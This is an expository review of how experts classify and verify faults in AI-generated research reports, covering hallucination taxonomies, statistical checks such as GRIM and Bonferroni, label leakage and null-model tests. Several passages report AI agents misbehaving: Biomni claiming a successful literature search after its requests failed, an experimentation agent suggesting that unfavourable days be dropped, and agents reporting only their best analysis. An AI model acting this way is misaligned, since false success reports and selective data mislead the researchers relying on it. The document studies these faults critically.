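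### Other ways to divide faults

Auditors in neighbouring fields sort faults differently. In *Can large language models serve as consultants for forensic cause of death analysis?*, Fu, Qin and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the records of 118 deaths and asked for a coroner's report on each. Two forensic pathologists noted which of six types of hallucination each report contained. Fu and colleagues borrowed the six types from a study of user reviews of mobile apps, and the types fit coroner's reports imperfectly. Two of them, stepping out of character and repeating a phrase endlessly, accounted for only one case between them, from a smaller model tested on 30 of the deaths.

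The forensic scheme has no separate category for biological contradictions. Its "factual incorrectness" category covers claims that conflict with the case file, such as a wrong organ weight, and claims that conflict with forensic science. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro described a dead person's scrapes as scalds from hot water, although the tissue samples lacked the damage that marks a scald. The category therefore combines errors that careful copying would prevent, like the wrong weight, with errors that only knowledge of pathology would prevent, like the scalds.

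Parkington, Joseph and colleagues (2026), in *Leveraging prompt-driven generative AI for systematic reviews in digital psychiatry*, tested three modes of GPT-5 on the steps of a systematic review, a structured summary of all the research on a question. They sorted the faults into six types: fabrication, omission, misclassification, misinterpretation, over-inclusion and faulty reasoning. In one case of omission, a mode extracted only 11% of the outcomes it was supposed to collect.

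Parkington and colleagues found no fabricated study content. However, they defined fabrication as "unsupported or invented content" and over-inclusion as "unsupported or irrelevant information", so an unsupported statement could fit either category. One mode inferred that study participants had additional illnesses, which they describe as a bias. If the studies didn't mention those illnesses, a stricter auditor might have counted the inferences as fabrications.

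One clinical audit separated legitimate inferences from hallucinations. *Prompt Architecture as a High-Impact Design Factor in Expert-Rated Clinical Documentation Quality* (Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena, Frutos-Reoyo and colleagues, 2026) compared ten hospital discharge reports, phrase by phrase, with the patients' progress notes. A phrase counted as a "deduction" if the notes didn't state it but a clinician could reasonably infer it. For example, a report might describe a patient as at risk of falling when the notes mention only an unsteady walk. Phrases that were clearly wrong, or that nobody could infer from the notes, counted as hallucinations.

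Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2026), in *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation*, were more lenient still. They had AI agents rewrite 51 published papers from a short summary and the original tables, figures and reference list. A language model then labelled each claim in the new version as supported by the original paper, contradictory to it, or neutral, meaning absent from the original but reasonable and compatible with it. The model also graded contradictions as major or minor, and only major ones counted as hallucinations. An agent could therefore invent a plausible detail about a method without adding to its hallucination count.

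The schemes differ most in how they treat unsupported statements and omissions:

| Scheme | What auditors label | A plausible statement with no support | An omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues | Faults that reviewers notice | Hallucination | No named category |
| Fu and colleagues | Whole reports, yes or no for each type | Fabricated information | No category, but it can lower a separate quality score |
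| Parkington and colleagues | Output from each step of the review | Fabrication or over-inclusion | Omission |
| Eceizabarrena-Matxinandiarena and colleagues | Phrases | Deduction if a clinician could infer it, otherwise hallucination | No category |
| Miyai and colleagues | Claims | Neutral | No category, but a separate score measures coverage |

The same report could have no hallucinations under one of these schemes and several under another. Anyone comparing hallucination rates between studies should look first at how each study classified unsupported but plausible statements.

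Another way to sort faults is by location. *To Err Is Human* (2025) describes an AI checker that searched 2,500 published AI papers for mistakes. Of the mistakes it reported, 54.0% were in formulas, 31.4% in text, 9.3% in tables or figures and 5.3% in cross-references. People should find it easy to agree on where a fault is, but its location reveals little about what went wrong. A wrong number in a table could come from a typing error, a faulty analysis or invention.

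### One fault in several categories

The clearest overlap in the CoDaS study concerns triglycerides, a type of fat in the blood. Under statistical errors, Kim and colleagues quote a reviewer who criticized Data Science Agent for "a textbook example of definitional label leakage". Under biological contradictions, they quote the same reviewer using the same phrase about a report that had "discovered" triglycerides as the top predictor of metabolic syndrome. The two quotations appear to be parts of one comment, but it is unclear from the paper whether the reviewer raised one flag or two.

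Doctors diagnose metabolic syndrome when a patient has at least three of five signs: a large waist, high blood pressure, high fasting glucose, low HDL cholesterol and high triglycerides. Triglycerides will predict the syndrome in any dataset because they are part of its definition.

This fault fits "statistical error" well, since label leakage is a flaw in the analysis. It is also a logical flaw, because the argument is circular. "Biological contradiction" fits poorly, since the claim agrees with medical knowledge. The reviewer may have chosen that category because noticing the problem takes medical knowledge. If the report presented the result as a discovery, someone could also call it a hallucination, since there was nothing to discover, but the number behind the claim came from a real calculation. A reviewer who thought the result was true but useless might pick "other".

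The other schemes would classify this error in still more ways. Parkington and colleagues would probably call it faulty reasoning, and Fu and colleagues would call it a logical inconsistency, a type that includes "clearly flawed reasoning". An auditor who used the clinical scheme and checked the sentence against the system's saved output would mark it as supported, because triglycerides did come top. Miyai and colleagues' method wouldn't work here, because it needs an original paper to compare the report with, and there isn't one.

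The reviewer's flag may also be mistaken. Kim and colleagues describe Data Science Agent's task as sorting people by insulin resistance, not metabolic syndrome. The reviewer was right if the report did switch to metabolic syndrome. But if the reviewer used that term loosely, the label's definition caused no leakage, because the usual insulin-resistance index does not include triglycerides.

Other comments in the study are just as hard to place. One reviewer complained of "fatal statistical errors" because Data Science Agent had run 159 tests without correcting for multiple testing, and Kim and colleagues quote this as an example of a logic error. A single reviewer described similar behaviour by Biomni in two comments. The comment that Biomni reported a successful literature search after its database requests had failed appears under hallucination, while the comment that it was "congratulating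 itself for work it explicitly failed to produce" appears under logic.

The wrong citations in a CoDaS report were also classed as hallucinations, which is a strong word if they were only clerical errors. Miyai and colleagues count citation errors separately, and under their rule CoDaS would have had no hallucination flags.

### How the filing rule changes the counts

Data Science Agent received 5 flags for statistics, 5 for logic and 4 for biology, so its weaknesses look evenly spread. Suppose that the complaint about 159 tests was one of the logic flags, and that the triglyceride comment produced one flag for statistics and one for biology. Counting every fault in the analysis once, as a statistical error, would change the counts to 6, 4 and 3. Statistics would then be the main weakness, though the system's total would fall only from 16 to 15.

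Totals are usually steadier than category counts because moving a flag from one category to another leaves the total unchanged. In *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review*, for example, Ansari (2026) sorted 100 invented citations from papers accepted at NeurIPS, a major AI conference. He gave each citation a primary category for its most obvious feature and a secondary one for another feature. A working link to an unrelated paper was the primary problem in four citations and the secondary problem in another 29. The number of citations with a misleading link is therefore 4 or 33, depending on whether secondary categories are counted, but the total is 100 either way.

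The effect can be large enough to change a comparison. In the clinical audit, hallucinations made up 22.6% of phrases in reports by doctors and 1.4% in reports that GPT-5.2 wrote section by section. If deductions had also counted as hallucinations, the figures would have been 33.7% and 26.6%. A sixteenfold difference would have shrunk to a modest one, with the same phrases and the same judgements about each. (The audit included only two reports by doctors, who may also have known things about their patients that weren't in the notes.)

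Totals change when auditors count one fault twice or disagree about what to count. With the older models that Miyai and colleagues tested, Anthropic's Claude Code averaged 12.0 hallucinations per paper and OpenAI's Codex averaged 10.2. Claude Code also averaged 3.5 citations per paper that weren't in the supplied reference list, while Codex had none. If those citations counted as hallucinations, as wrong references did for the CoDaS reviewer, the gap between the two agents would grow from 1.8 to 5.3 per paper.

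### How serious is each fault?

A total fault count gives every fault the same weight, so in the CoDaS table the typesetting fault counts as much as a complaint that "fundamentally invalidates the primary claims". Severity grades can separate the two only if they measure consequences.

Miyai and colleagues grade faults mostly by the kind of claim. Wrong numbers, invented results and incorrect descriptions of methods are major, while sweeping generalisations and imprecise wording are minor. A wrong digit in an unimportant table could therefore be graded more severely than a claim that a weak correlation is ready for use in patients, although the claim could do far more harm. Fei and colleagues found that overclaiming was one of the most common faults in AI research reports, and a count limited to major contradictions would miss much of it.

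Miyai and colleagues checked 97 of the claims that the software had labelled as major contradictions and found that 96% were genuine. They didn't check how many serious errors the software had labelled as minor or neutral.

A severity grade can also mean different things for different types of fault. *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026) describes a test in which researchers planted faults of three severity grades in papers. The top grade included a citation that reversed the cited paper's conclusion and percentages that added up to more than 100. The researchers matched the grades within each type of fault but not between types, so these two faults may not be equally serious or equally hard to find. A count of all the top-grade faults in a paper would therefore have no clear meaning.

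A better measure of severity is whether the report's main conclusion would still hold if the fault is real. Similarly, the developers of *FLAWS* (2025), another test with planted errors, designed each error to undermine one of a paper's key claims, because they thought a fixed list of error types would miss some mistakes and might not suit every field. Genuine leakage from triglycerides would be severe because it would invalidate the main finding. The faulty confidence interval in the CoDaS report would be mild if, as the CoDaS developers concluded, the analysis behind it was sound. However, reviewers have to agree on what the main conclusion is, and a report that lists 34 candidate biomarkers may not have one.

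### Ways to deal with the overlap

The simplest solution is to assign each fault to one category by a written rule. For example, reviewers could file a fault under the earliest step that went wrong, which would make the triglyceride claim a statistical error. The category counts then add up to the total number of faults. But any such rule hides information, as Ansari's four misleading links show, and favours some categories over others. Many false biological claims begin with a bad analysis, so this rule would make biological contradictions look rare even if they were common.

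Reviewers can instead attach several tags to each fault or report, which keeps the information but makes the numbers harder to add up. Fu and colleagues recorded factual errors in 27 of GPT-4o's reports, fabrications in 11, irrelevant output in 13 and logical inconsistencies in 8. That makes 59 tags, but a report could have several. The number of reports with at least one tag could be anywhere from 27 to 59 of the 118, or between 23% and 50%. Publishing that one extra number would have settled it. (The percentages printed beside these counts don't fit 118 cases, so the counts are the safer guide.)

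A more thorough form has separate fields for what is wrong, how it arose and how much it matters. The triglyceride fault would be recorded as label leakage, with an unknown origin, that invalidates the main claim. Separate fields avoid the confusion caused by words such as "hallucination", which some people use for any unsupported statement and others only for inventions. But the form takes more work to fill in, and reviewers who have only the finished report often have to leave the origin blank because they can rarely tell how a fault arose.

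More detailed sorting also leaves fewer examples in each category. Five kinds of fault, three possible origins and two grades of severity make 30 combinations, and the CoDaS study had only 54 flags to divide among them. *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?* (2026) describes a list of 62 types of error in psychology papers, which its developers used to plant 100 errors. Such a long list helps to vary the planted errors, but fewer than two errors per type, on average, are too few to show which types are common or hard to find.

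The easiest improvement for a study as small as the CoDaS one would be to number each distinct fault and publish the reviewers' written reasons in full. Readers could then see whether the triglyceride complaint was counted as one flag or two, and could re-sort the faults if they disagreed with the original sorting.

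## How does an expert show that a report's statistics are wrong?

Reviewers can often prove that a report contains a statistical error, even if they disagree about how to classify it. For some errors, they need only the report and a calculator. Others show up only in the system's code or when an expert repeats the analysis.

### Contradictions on the page

A reader can see that a confidence interval in a CoDaS report excludes its own estimate, but not why. Kim and colleagues don't explain the error, but their methods suggest one possible cause. CoDaS calculates intervals by repeatedly resampling a validation set, while the correlations in its main lists of biomarkers come from the whole sample. The report may have combined a correlation from the whole sample with an interval from the smaller validation set, in which case each number could be right on its own.

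An expert can also check the width of a confidence interval, which depends mostly on the sample size. For a correlation near 0.25 in 7,497 people, a 95% interval should be about 0.04 wide, which matches CoDaS's interval of 0.23 to 0.27. The intervals for the student data are about as wide as they would be for 704 independent people. But the 704 records come from only 497 students, and a second year of data from the same student adds less information than a new student would. With 497 records, the interval for evening calls would run from −0.23 to −0.06 instead of −0.22 to −0.07. The correct interval is probably between these two, which would make the published one slightly too narrow.

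Another check, the GRIM test (short for "granularity-related inconsistency of means"), applies to averages of whole-number data. Nick Brown and James Heathers proposed it in 2016. Suppose a paper reports that 19 people gave whole-number ratings with an average of 3.48. The ratings must add up to a whole number, but a total of 66 gives an average of 3.47 and 67 gives 3.53, so 3.48 is impossible. Brown and Heathers found at least one impossible average in 36 of the 71 psychology articles they could test. An impossible average may come from a typing error, a wrong sample size or invented data, and the test can't show which.

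The physicians' ratings of CoDaS's biomarkers pass the GRIM test. Twelve physicians rated each biomarker's validity in whole numbers, so every average must be a multiple of one twelfth, and all 17 are. Only about 12 in 100 two-decimal numbers would pass by chance. But GRIM is of little use for most results in a biomarker report, because any two-decimal average is possible with 100 or more people, and many measurements from wearables aren't whole numbers.

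Readers can also recalculate p-values. Nuijten, Hartgerink and colleagues (2015) used a program called statcheck to recalculate more than 250,000 of them in *The prevalence of statistical reporting errors in psychology (1985–2013)*. The program finds each test statistic and its degrees of freedom (a number that usually reflects the sample size) in the text, calculates the p-value and compares it with the reported one. It allows for rounding. For example, a t-statistic of 2.0 with 28 degrees of freedom gives a p-value of 0.055, which seems to contradict a report of "p < .05". But the 2.0 could have been rounded from 2.05, which gives 0.0498, so the program doesn't mark it as an error.

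About half of the psychology articles with readable results had at least one inconsistent p-value, and one in eight had an inconsistency that changed whether a result counted as significant. People wrote these articles, so a single inconsistent p-value doesn't make an AI-generated report worse than a typical psychology paper.

Statcheck reads only results in the exact format of the American Psychological Association, and it misses most tables. When Nuijten and colleagues compared it with a manual check, it had read 67.5% of the results. It would skip a typical CoDaS result such as "ρ = 0.252, p < 0.001" because no degrees of freedom are given. It can also wrongly flag p-values that researchers have properly corrected for multiple testing.

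No published study seems to have run GRIM or statcheck on AI-written reports. *TAB-AUDIT* (2026), which presents a method for detecting AI-fabricated tables, notes that neither tool was designed for papers that a language model can write in full. Both tools check only whether the reported numbers are consistent with one another. As *Beyond fabrication* points out, consistent numbers may still come from the wrong run, and a carefully invented number could pass both checks.

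### 159 tests without a correction

One reviewer complained that Data Science Agent had run 159 tests at p < 0.05 without correcting for multiple testing. If none of the 159 measures were related to the disease, each would still have a 5% chance of passing, so about eight would pass on average (159 × 0.05 = 7.95). If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false positive would be 1 − 0.95¹⁵⁹, or 99.97%. Many wearable measures overlap, so the true chance is probably lower, but the expected number is still about eight.

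The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides 0.05 by the number of tests. With 159 tests, a result would need a p-value below 0.00031. This keeps the chance of even one false positive to 5% or less, but it can discard real findings. CoDaS uses the more lenient Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which aims to keep false positives to about 5% of the findings that pass. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and gives each its own threshold, which here is 0.00031 for the smallest, twice that for the second and ten times that for the tenth. The procedure finds the largest p-value that is below its threshold, then keeps that result and all those with smaller p-values.

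A reader can establish that the correction is missing if the report lists its tests and describes its methods accurately. Whether the omission "fundamentally invalidates the primary claims", as the reviewer wrote, depends partly on how many of the 159 tests were significant. If 12 were, most of those results could be flukes, but if 100 were, most would probably be real.

It also depends on the dataset, which Kim and colleagues don't identify. Among 7,497 people, a correlation of about 0.02 gives p < 0.05 and one of about 0.04 passes the Bonferroni threshold, so any correlation strong enough to be interesting would pass both. With 497 students, the thresholds are about 0.09 and 0.16, so the correction could remove much of the list.

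Some of CoDaS's corrected p-values also look doubtful. In the student data, Kim and colleagues report a correlation of 0.126 between irregular times of falling asleep and the depression score, with a corrected p-value below 0.001. Even if all 704 records were independent, the uncorrected p-value would be about 0.0008. The dataset has thousands of measures, and correcting for even a few dozen mostly unrelated ones would raise it well above 0.001. The published value may be uncorrected, or the correction may have covered only a handful of tests. With 497 independent records, the p-value would be about 0.005 before any correction. Kim and colleagues do call this finding exploratory.

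Readers can correct only for the tests they know about, but an AI agent can quickly try many analyses and report the best one. *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths* (2026) warns that the reported analysis can use standard methods and reproducible code yet still be unusual among those the agent could have reported.

Agents sometimes help users do this too. *Learnings and Pitfalls from AI-Assisted A/B Experimentation at Scale* (2026) describes an agent that helps staff run experiments and, in some sessions, suggested removing data from unfavourable days to get a positive result. The team behind the agent now audits completed sessions for this kind of behaviour, which outsiders can't do with only the final report.

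Models differ in how often they comply with such requests. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) asked agents to lead with the most statistically compelling finding. Based on a keyword search, Anthropic's Sonnet declined in 97.1% of reruns and OpenAI's GPT-6-Luna declined in 3 of 3,000.

### When a model scores below chance

Another reviewer noted that Data Science Agent had reported an AUC below 0.5, "implying the model is predicting the wrong class". This was probably the AUC of 0.429 for insulin resistance. Reversed labels are one possible cause of such a score, because a model that has learned a real pattern will then rank people the wrong way round.

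Noise is one possible explanation for the AUC of 0.429. With about a thousand people, noise typically moves a useless model's AUC about 0.018 away from 0.5. If the model was scored on all 1,078 people, 0.429 is about four times that distance below 0.5, so noise is a poor explanation. If it was scored on only a fifth of them, the typical movement would be about 0.039, and 0.429 would be much less surprising. Everyone was probably scored, because Kim and colleagues describe the score as cross-validated, which means that the program divided people into groups and tested the model on each group in turn.

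Reversed labels don't explain the low AUC well either. Reversing the predictions would raise it only to 0.571, but HDL cholesterol, which is in the same dataset and has a correlation of −0.38 with insulin resistance, should reach roughly 0.67 by itself. A competent model with reversed labels should therefore have scored 0.33 or lower. Data Science Agent apparently had the blood test results, since it ranked sodium and chloride among the top markers.

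Kim and colleagues blame overfitting, meaning the model learned quirks of its training data, but overfitting normally pulls the score towards 0.5, not below it. The way the program combined the test groups could also matter. When one group contains more patients than average, the remaining training data contain fewer, so the model tends to give that group lower risk scores. Pooling the groups can then push a useless model's score below 0.5.

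The reviewer was right that something looked wrong, but the AUC alone isn't enough to identify the problem. An expert would need to check in the code which class the program labelled as 1, whether it still matched each person's predictors to the right outcome, and how it combined the scores.

### What the code reveals

When Luo and colleagues tested a system called Agent Laboratory on data with 30% of the labels flipped, one run reported an accuracy of 71%, slightly more than a valid method should reach. The code showed that the system had used only part of the data. In another run, the system created its own dataset but reported an accuracy of 66%, which would not have made a reader suspicious.

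Code can also reveal that a system did steps in the wrong order. A reviewer complained that Biomni had imputed missing values before dividing people into training and test sets. Imputation means filling gaps, for example with the median of everyone else's values. If the system imputes before dividing, people in the test set influence the training data, and the test is no longer fully independent.

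Using the test set to fill in missing values is a fault, but its effect is often tiny. Only 3% of values are missing in the large depression dataset, and leaving out the test set would barely change a median. The risk is greater in the student data, where over half the values are missing. It is greatest when the method uses the outcome to guess missing predictors, because the predictors then contain information about the outcome. An expert can measure the effect by repeating the imputation with the training set alone and comparing the scores. If the complaint was about the Biomni report with an AUC of 0.517, the leak can't have raised the score much.

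CoDaS's developers may have made the same mistake. They filled gaps in the student data with the median for that year's students, and they don't say whether they split the data first.

Label leakage can do much more damage. CoDaS is supposed to exclude glucose and insulin, the two components of the insulin-resistance index, from its predictors, but the square of glucose still entered the analysis. Squaring glucose leaves everyone in the same order, so the square carries essentially the same information.

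The candidate biomarker passed 10 of CoDaS's 11 checks because most of them test whether a correlation is stable, and a correlation caused by leakage is very stable. A CoDaS agent assigned to defend candidate biomarkers argued for keeping it because of those results. A critic agent rejected it because of how the measure was constructed.

CoDaS also has a more mechanical safeguard, which removes any candidate whose rank correlation with an excluded variable is above 0.85. Glucose and its square, for example, have a rank correlation of exactly 1. An expert with the data can run the same check in minutes.

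Kim and colleagues had switched off both this safeguard and the debate between agents in the run that explained 96% of the variation in insulin resistance. Something derived from insulin had probably leaked into that run along with squared glucose, because the index also depends on insulin, which varies widely between people with similar glucose.

Partial leaks are harder to catch. CoDaS's top finding was that people with irregular sleep score higher on an eight-item depression questionnaire, but one of the items is about sleep. Bad sleep could therefore raise the score even in someone with no other symptoms. Of the 12 physicians who reviewed this finding, 11 rated its validity at 4 or 5 out of 5, and one gave it a 1 because of this overlap. The correlation is only 0.252, far too low for the 0.85 rule to flag. As with the triglyceride complaint, a reviewer has to know how doctors define or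 measure the condition to spot the problem. Kim and colleagues acknowledge the overlap, but they don't report the obvious test of recalculating the correlation without the sleep item.

### Repeating the analysis with random genes

A finding may be no better than chance even if the numbers agree and the code is sound. In *When AI Does Science*, Humza Nusrat and Omar Nusrat tested this for three hypotheses that Kosmos generated about radiation biology.

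Kosmos's first hypothesis was about genes that help cells respond to damaged DNA. It proposed that the activity of these genes before irradiation predicts how strongly cells respond through p53, a protein that can stop damaged cells from dividing. Nusrat and Nusrat tested this as follows:

1. In each of four human cell lines, they averaged the activity of the five DNA-damage genes that Kosmos had named.
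2. They measured the p53 response as the average change in nine genes that p53 controls, six hours after irradiation.
3. They calculated the correlation between the two, which was −0.40. Lines with more active DNA-damage genes had a slightly weaker p53 response.
4. They replaced the five genes with five random ones and recalculated the correlation, 10,000 times in all.
5. They counted how often random genes gave a correlation at least as strong, in either direction. The answer was 75.6% of the time, or an empirical p-value of 0.756.

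The 10,000 random results are a null model, which shows what the analysis produces when the chosen genes are not special. Nusrat and Nusrat used the same approach for the other hypotheses.

| Hypothesis | Data | Result | Random genes that did at least as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNA-damage genes predict the p53 response | 4 cell lines | Correlation −0.40 | 75.6% |
| OGT predicts how far radiation turns genes down | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.23 | 34.1% |
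| CDO1 predicts how far radiation turns genes up | 16 cell lines | Correlation 0.70 | 0.39% |
| A 12-gene signature predicts prostate cancer recurrence | 248 patients | Concordance index 0.613 | 1.66% |
| The same signature, by a second measure | 248 patients | Hazard ratio 2.46 | 37.4% |

Four cell lines are too few to support Nusrat and Nusrat's conclusion that the first hypothesis was false. There are only 24 ways to rank four lines, and 18 of them (75%) give a correlation of at least 0.40 in one direction or the other. A perfect ranking would have a p-value of 2/24, or 0.083, so the hypothesis would probably have failed the usual 0.05 threshold even if it were true. A rough 95% confidence interval for the correlation runs from −0.98 to 0.91, which covers almost every possible value. "Inconclusive", one of the three verdicts that Nusrat and Nusrat recommend, would fit better. They did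 show that Kosmos had no good reason to present the link as a discovery.

The second hypothesis named two genes, OGT and CDO1, as predictors of how breast cancer cells respond to radiation. Nusrat and Nusrat took the 250 genes whose response varied most between cell lines and sorted them into three clusters. They compared OGT with the cluster that radiation turned down most, and CDO1 with the one it turned up most. OGT did no better than many random genes, while CDO1 did better than all but 39 of 10,000 random genes.

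Nusrat and Nusrat call the CDO1 result well supported, but its strength depends on how Kosmos chose the gene. If Kosmos had searched 20,000 genes for strong correlations, it would have found about 78 at least as strong as CDO1's. The result would be much more impressive if Kosmos had picked CDO1 from the literature before looking at the data. Nusrat and Nusrat think the literature may have guided Kosmos, but they don't establish that it chose the gene first. They also used the same dataset as Kosmos, so a correlation that arose by chance would show up again in their analysis.

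For the third hypothesis, Nusrat and Nusrat averaged the activity of 12 genes to give each prostate cancer patient a risk score. The concordance index, which is similar to an AUC, is the chance that, of two patients, the one with the higher score has a recurrence first. The hazard ratio of 2.46 means that the rate of recurrence rises 2.46-fold for each extra unit of the score. Nusrat and Nusrat judged the result ambiguous because the 12-gene signature had an unusually good concordance index but an unremarkable hazard ratio.

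The second comparison may be unfair, because a hazard ratio depends on the spread of the scores. If a signature's score hardly varies between patients, a one-unit increase is large relative to that variation, and the hazard ratio can be large even when the signature predicts poorly. Nusrat and Nusrat don't mention adjusting for this. The first comparison may be too generous, since it counted only random signatures for which a high score meant earlier recurrence. A signature that predicts equally well in the opposite direction is just as useful once reversed. Counting both directions would probably raise the p-value from 0.017 to about 0.03. The audit also ran five tests, so the Bonferroni threshold is 0.01, which only CDO1 meets.

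A standard test gave the 12-gene signature a p-value of 0.007, lower than either p-value from comparing it with random genes. That test measures only whether the signature is associated with recurrence. Comparison with random genes is a stricter test in cancer, because the activity of many genes reflects how fast a tumour is growing, so even a random set may predict the outcome.

Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that random genes are an imperfect comparison. The expression of genes that work together, such as those that respond to DNA damage, tends to rise and fall together, while that of random genes mostly doesn't. A fairer null model would use sets of genes that are as strongly correlated as the ones Kosmos chose.

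Their null models also leave out the search that led Kosmos to its hypotheses. *Inference after coding agents* describes a correction that includes the search. Researchers run the agent many times on data with no real effect, keep the runs that report the same analysis as the original, and rank the original p-value among the p-values from those runs. In one example, the original p-value was 0.027, and 51 of 100 new runs reported the same analysis. If many of the 51 had p-values that low, the original finding would be unremarkable, even if every calculation behind it was correct. An expert can't make this correction from the finished report alone, because it requires running the agent again.

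## When is a claim biologically wrong, and when is it only new?

Even a correctly calculated result can make no biological sense, though a claim that sounds absurd may turn out to be a discovery. Reviewers in the CoDaS study flagged six biological contradictions, four in reports by Data Science Agent and two in reports by Biomni. Kim and colleagues quote the reasons for two of the six, and neither reason, as worded, describes a contradiction. One reviewer complained that sodium and chloride have "no established role" as direct markers of insulin resistance, and another that triglycerides predict metabolic syndrome by definition.

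### Four objections under one name

An expert who calls a claim biologically wrong may have any of four objections in mind.

| Objection | Example | What the expert has to show | A contradiction? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim conflicts with a measured fact | An AI coroner's report describes scrapes as scalds, but the tissue lacks the damage that marks a scald | The measurement | Yes |
| The claim breaks a known mechanism | Kosmos writes that carnosine does specialised work at the cell membrane, although carnosine dissolves in water | The chemistry or physiology that rules the claim out | Yes |
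| The claim is circular | Triglycerides "predict" metabolic syndrome | The definition of the outcome | No |
| No prior evidence supports the claim | Students whose phones meet a wider variety of WiFi networks are more depressed | That a proper search found nothing | No |

Measurements usually make a stronger case against a claim than mechanisms do, because the known mechanism may not be the only one. For example, carnosine is water-soluble but could still act partly at the surface of a membrane.

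A circular claim, such as the one about triglycerides, agrees so closely with known biology that it can look right even to someone who knows the field.

"No evidence" is the most ambiguous objection. It can mean that nobody has tested the claim, in which case the claim is only new. It can also mean that several good studies looked for the effect and found nothing, which is much more serious because the claim then conflicts with their measurements. The reviewer's phrase "no established role" could mean either.

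### Do sodium and chloride go with insulin resistance?

Other studies have found mixed results. People with high blood pressure were less likely to develop diabetes if they had more sodium in their blood, according to *Serum sodium level is inversely associated with new‐onset diabetes in hypertensive patients*. The quarter with the most sodium had 31% lower odds than the quarter with the least. That link is modest, and it is with diabetes rather than insulin resistance.

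*Sex differences in insulin resistance and associated metabolic and inflammatory markers*, a study of adults with and without HIV in Zambia, reports that neither sodium nor chloride in men's blood was associated with HOMA-IR, the usual index of insulin resistance. But triglycerides weren't either, although they are in many other studies, so the study may have been unable to detect even a well-known association.

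Salt intake seems to matter more. When researchers took volunteers from a salt-loading phase to a salt-depletion phase, their average HOMA-IR rose from 5.9 to 10.9, as *Antigen-Presenting Cell Isolevuglandins Link Salt Sensitivity of Blood Pressure to Insulin Resistance* reports. Studies of ordinary diets are less clear:

- In *Associations of Habitual Mineral Intake with New-Onset Prediabetes/Diabetes after Acute Pancreatitis*, people who ate more chloride had higher fasting insulin if their blood-sugar problems had followed pancreatitis, but lower fasting insulin if they had type 2 diabetes. The first of these links disappeared after statistical adjustment.
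- In *Higher dietary magnesium and potassium intake are associated with lower body fat*, people who ate more sodium relative to potassium had a higher HOMA-IR, but the link faded once the researchers adjusted for other nutrients.

The kidneys also keep blood sodium nearly constant whatever a person eats, so diet is a poor guide to its level. Sodium has some connection with insulin resistance, but none of these studies shows that blood sodium or chloride is a leading marker of it. On this evidence alone, a reviewer would classify the claim as unsupported rather than contradicted.

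The dataset itself provides better evidence. Metwally, Heydari and colleagues (2025) collected the data from 1,165 people for *Insulin Resistance Prediction From Wearables and Routine Blood Biomarkers*, and Kim and colleagues used 1,078 of those people. Metwally, Heydari and colleagues found that the correlation with HOMA-IR was 0.57 for glucose, 0.40 for triglycerides, −0.30 for HDL cholesterol, and between −0.1 and 0.1 for sodium, potassium and chloride. Squaring the correlations shows that triglycerides account for 16% of the variation in HOMA-IR, and sodium and chloride for less than 1% each.

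A report that puts sodium and chloride at the top of its list therefore conflicts with measurements of the same people. The reviewer was right to flag a contradiction, but the reason given didn't establish one.

Physiology also suggests that any link should be small. High glucose draws water into the blood, which dilutes sodium. A common rule of thumb is that sodium falls by about 1.6 mmol/L for every extra 100 mg/dL of glucose. In these data, median glucose was only 14 mg/dL higher in insulin-resistant people than in insulin-sensitive ones. That difference would lower sodium by about 0.2 mmol/L, and the normal range is about 10 mmol/L wide.

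It is unclear why the two electrolytes ranked highest. The random forest that Data Science Agent trained, a model that combines many decision trees, had the AUC of 0.429. If the ranking came from this model, it shows only which measurements the model relied on, and a model that can't predict the outcome may rely on irrelevant ones. Both high and low sodium could in principle matter, and an ordinary correlation would miss that pattern. But a random forest can use it, so if the pattern were in the data, the model should have predicted better than chance. The strange biology probably came from a broken analysis, and the flag would fit just as well under statistical errors.

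### When published measurements disagree

Comparing a claim with published measurements doesn't always show whether it is wrong or only new. In the same dataset, CoDaS found a correlation of 0.332 between white blood cell count and HOMA-IR. Metwally and colleagues had reported that standard blood-count results, including white cell counts, "did not differ significantly in their effect size" between insulin-resistant and insulin-sensitive people.

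Kim and colleagues acknowledge the discrepancy and suggest that a correlation across everyone has more power to detect an effect than a comparison of groups. That is true in general but can't explain a discrepancy this large. A correlation of 0.33 implies that average white cell counts in the two groups differ by roughly 0.7 standard deviations. With 300 people in one group and 459 in the other, that difference would be about ten times its standard error, so any reasonable test would detect it. Either one of the results is wrong, or the odd phrase about effect sizes means something else.

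CoDaS's result is the more believable one. White cell counts tend to rise with inflammation, and Metwally and colleagues themselves found more C-reactive protein, another sign of inflammation, in the insulin-resistant group. A reviewer who flagged the white cell result for contradicting the original study would probably have been wrong, even with a precise and relevant citation.

### Twelve physicians judge CoDaS's candidates

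Twelve physicians from the United States and South Korea had to judge this kind of claim when they rated CoDaS's candidate biomarkers. Their specialties ranged from endocrinology to radiology. Some were still in training, and their clinical experience since qualifying ranged from 0 to 27 years. Each physician rated 17 associations, for a total of 204 reviews. The panel spent about 25 hours in all, or roughly seven minutes per review.

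For each association, the physicians saw the measure, the outcome, the size of the effect and what that meant in practical units. They rated it from 1 to 5 on seven questions. The validity question was how confident they were that the association was genuine rather than an artefact.

The physicians gave their lowest validity rating, 1.75 on average, to the evening-call measure from the student data, whose correlation with depression had changed direction on held-out data. Kim and colleagues write that the physicians identified this reversal independently, but the physicians had no individual data and could have learned of it only from figures on the screen. The low rating shows that they took the reversal seriously when they saw it, but it isn't evidence that they could recognise a false association from the biology.

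CoDaS had suggested a plausible explanation for this association, that reduced evening communication reflects social withdrawal. But the explanation doesn't fit the measure, an "acrophase" (the time at which a daily rhythm peaks), which describes when calls happen and not how much people talk. It is also easy to invent an explanation for the opposite result, for example that worried relatives call depressed students more often.

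### A control that was true but useless

One of the 17 associations was a control. CoDaS had found that the ratio of triglycerides to HDL cholesterol correlated with HOMA-IR (0.542), but rejected it as a candidate. Doctors already use both measurements to assess metabolic risk. Kim and colleagues included the ratio to test whether the physicians could judge whether an association was real separately from whether it was useful.

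Ten physicians gave the ratio 5 for validity and two gave it 4, for an average of 4.83. It averaged 1.50 for what it would add to existing biomarkers. The other candidates from the same dataset averaged 3.95 for validity and 2.46 for added value. The high validity rating was reasonable, since researchers have found the association elsewhere too. *Assessment of Insulin Resistance and Body Composition in Children with Overweight*, for example, reports a higher ratio in insulin-resistant children than in the others.

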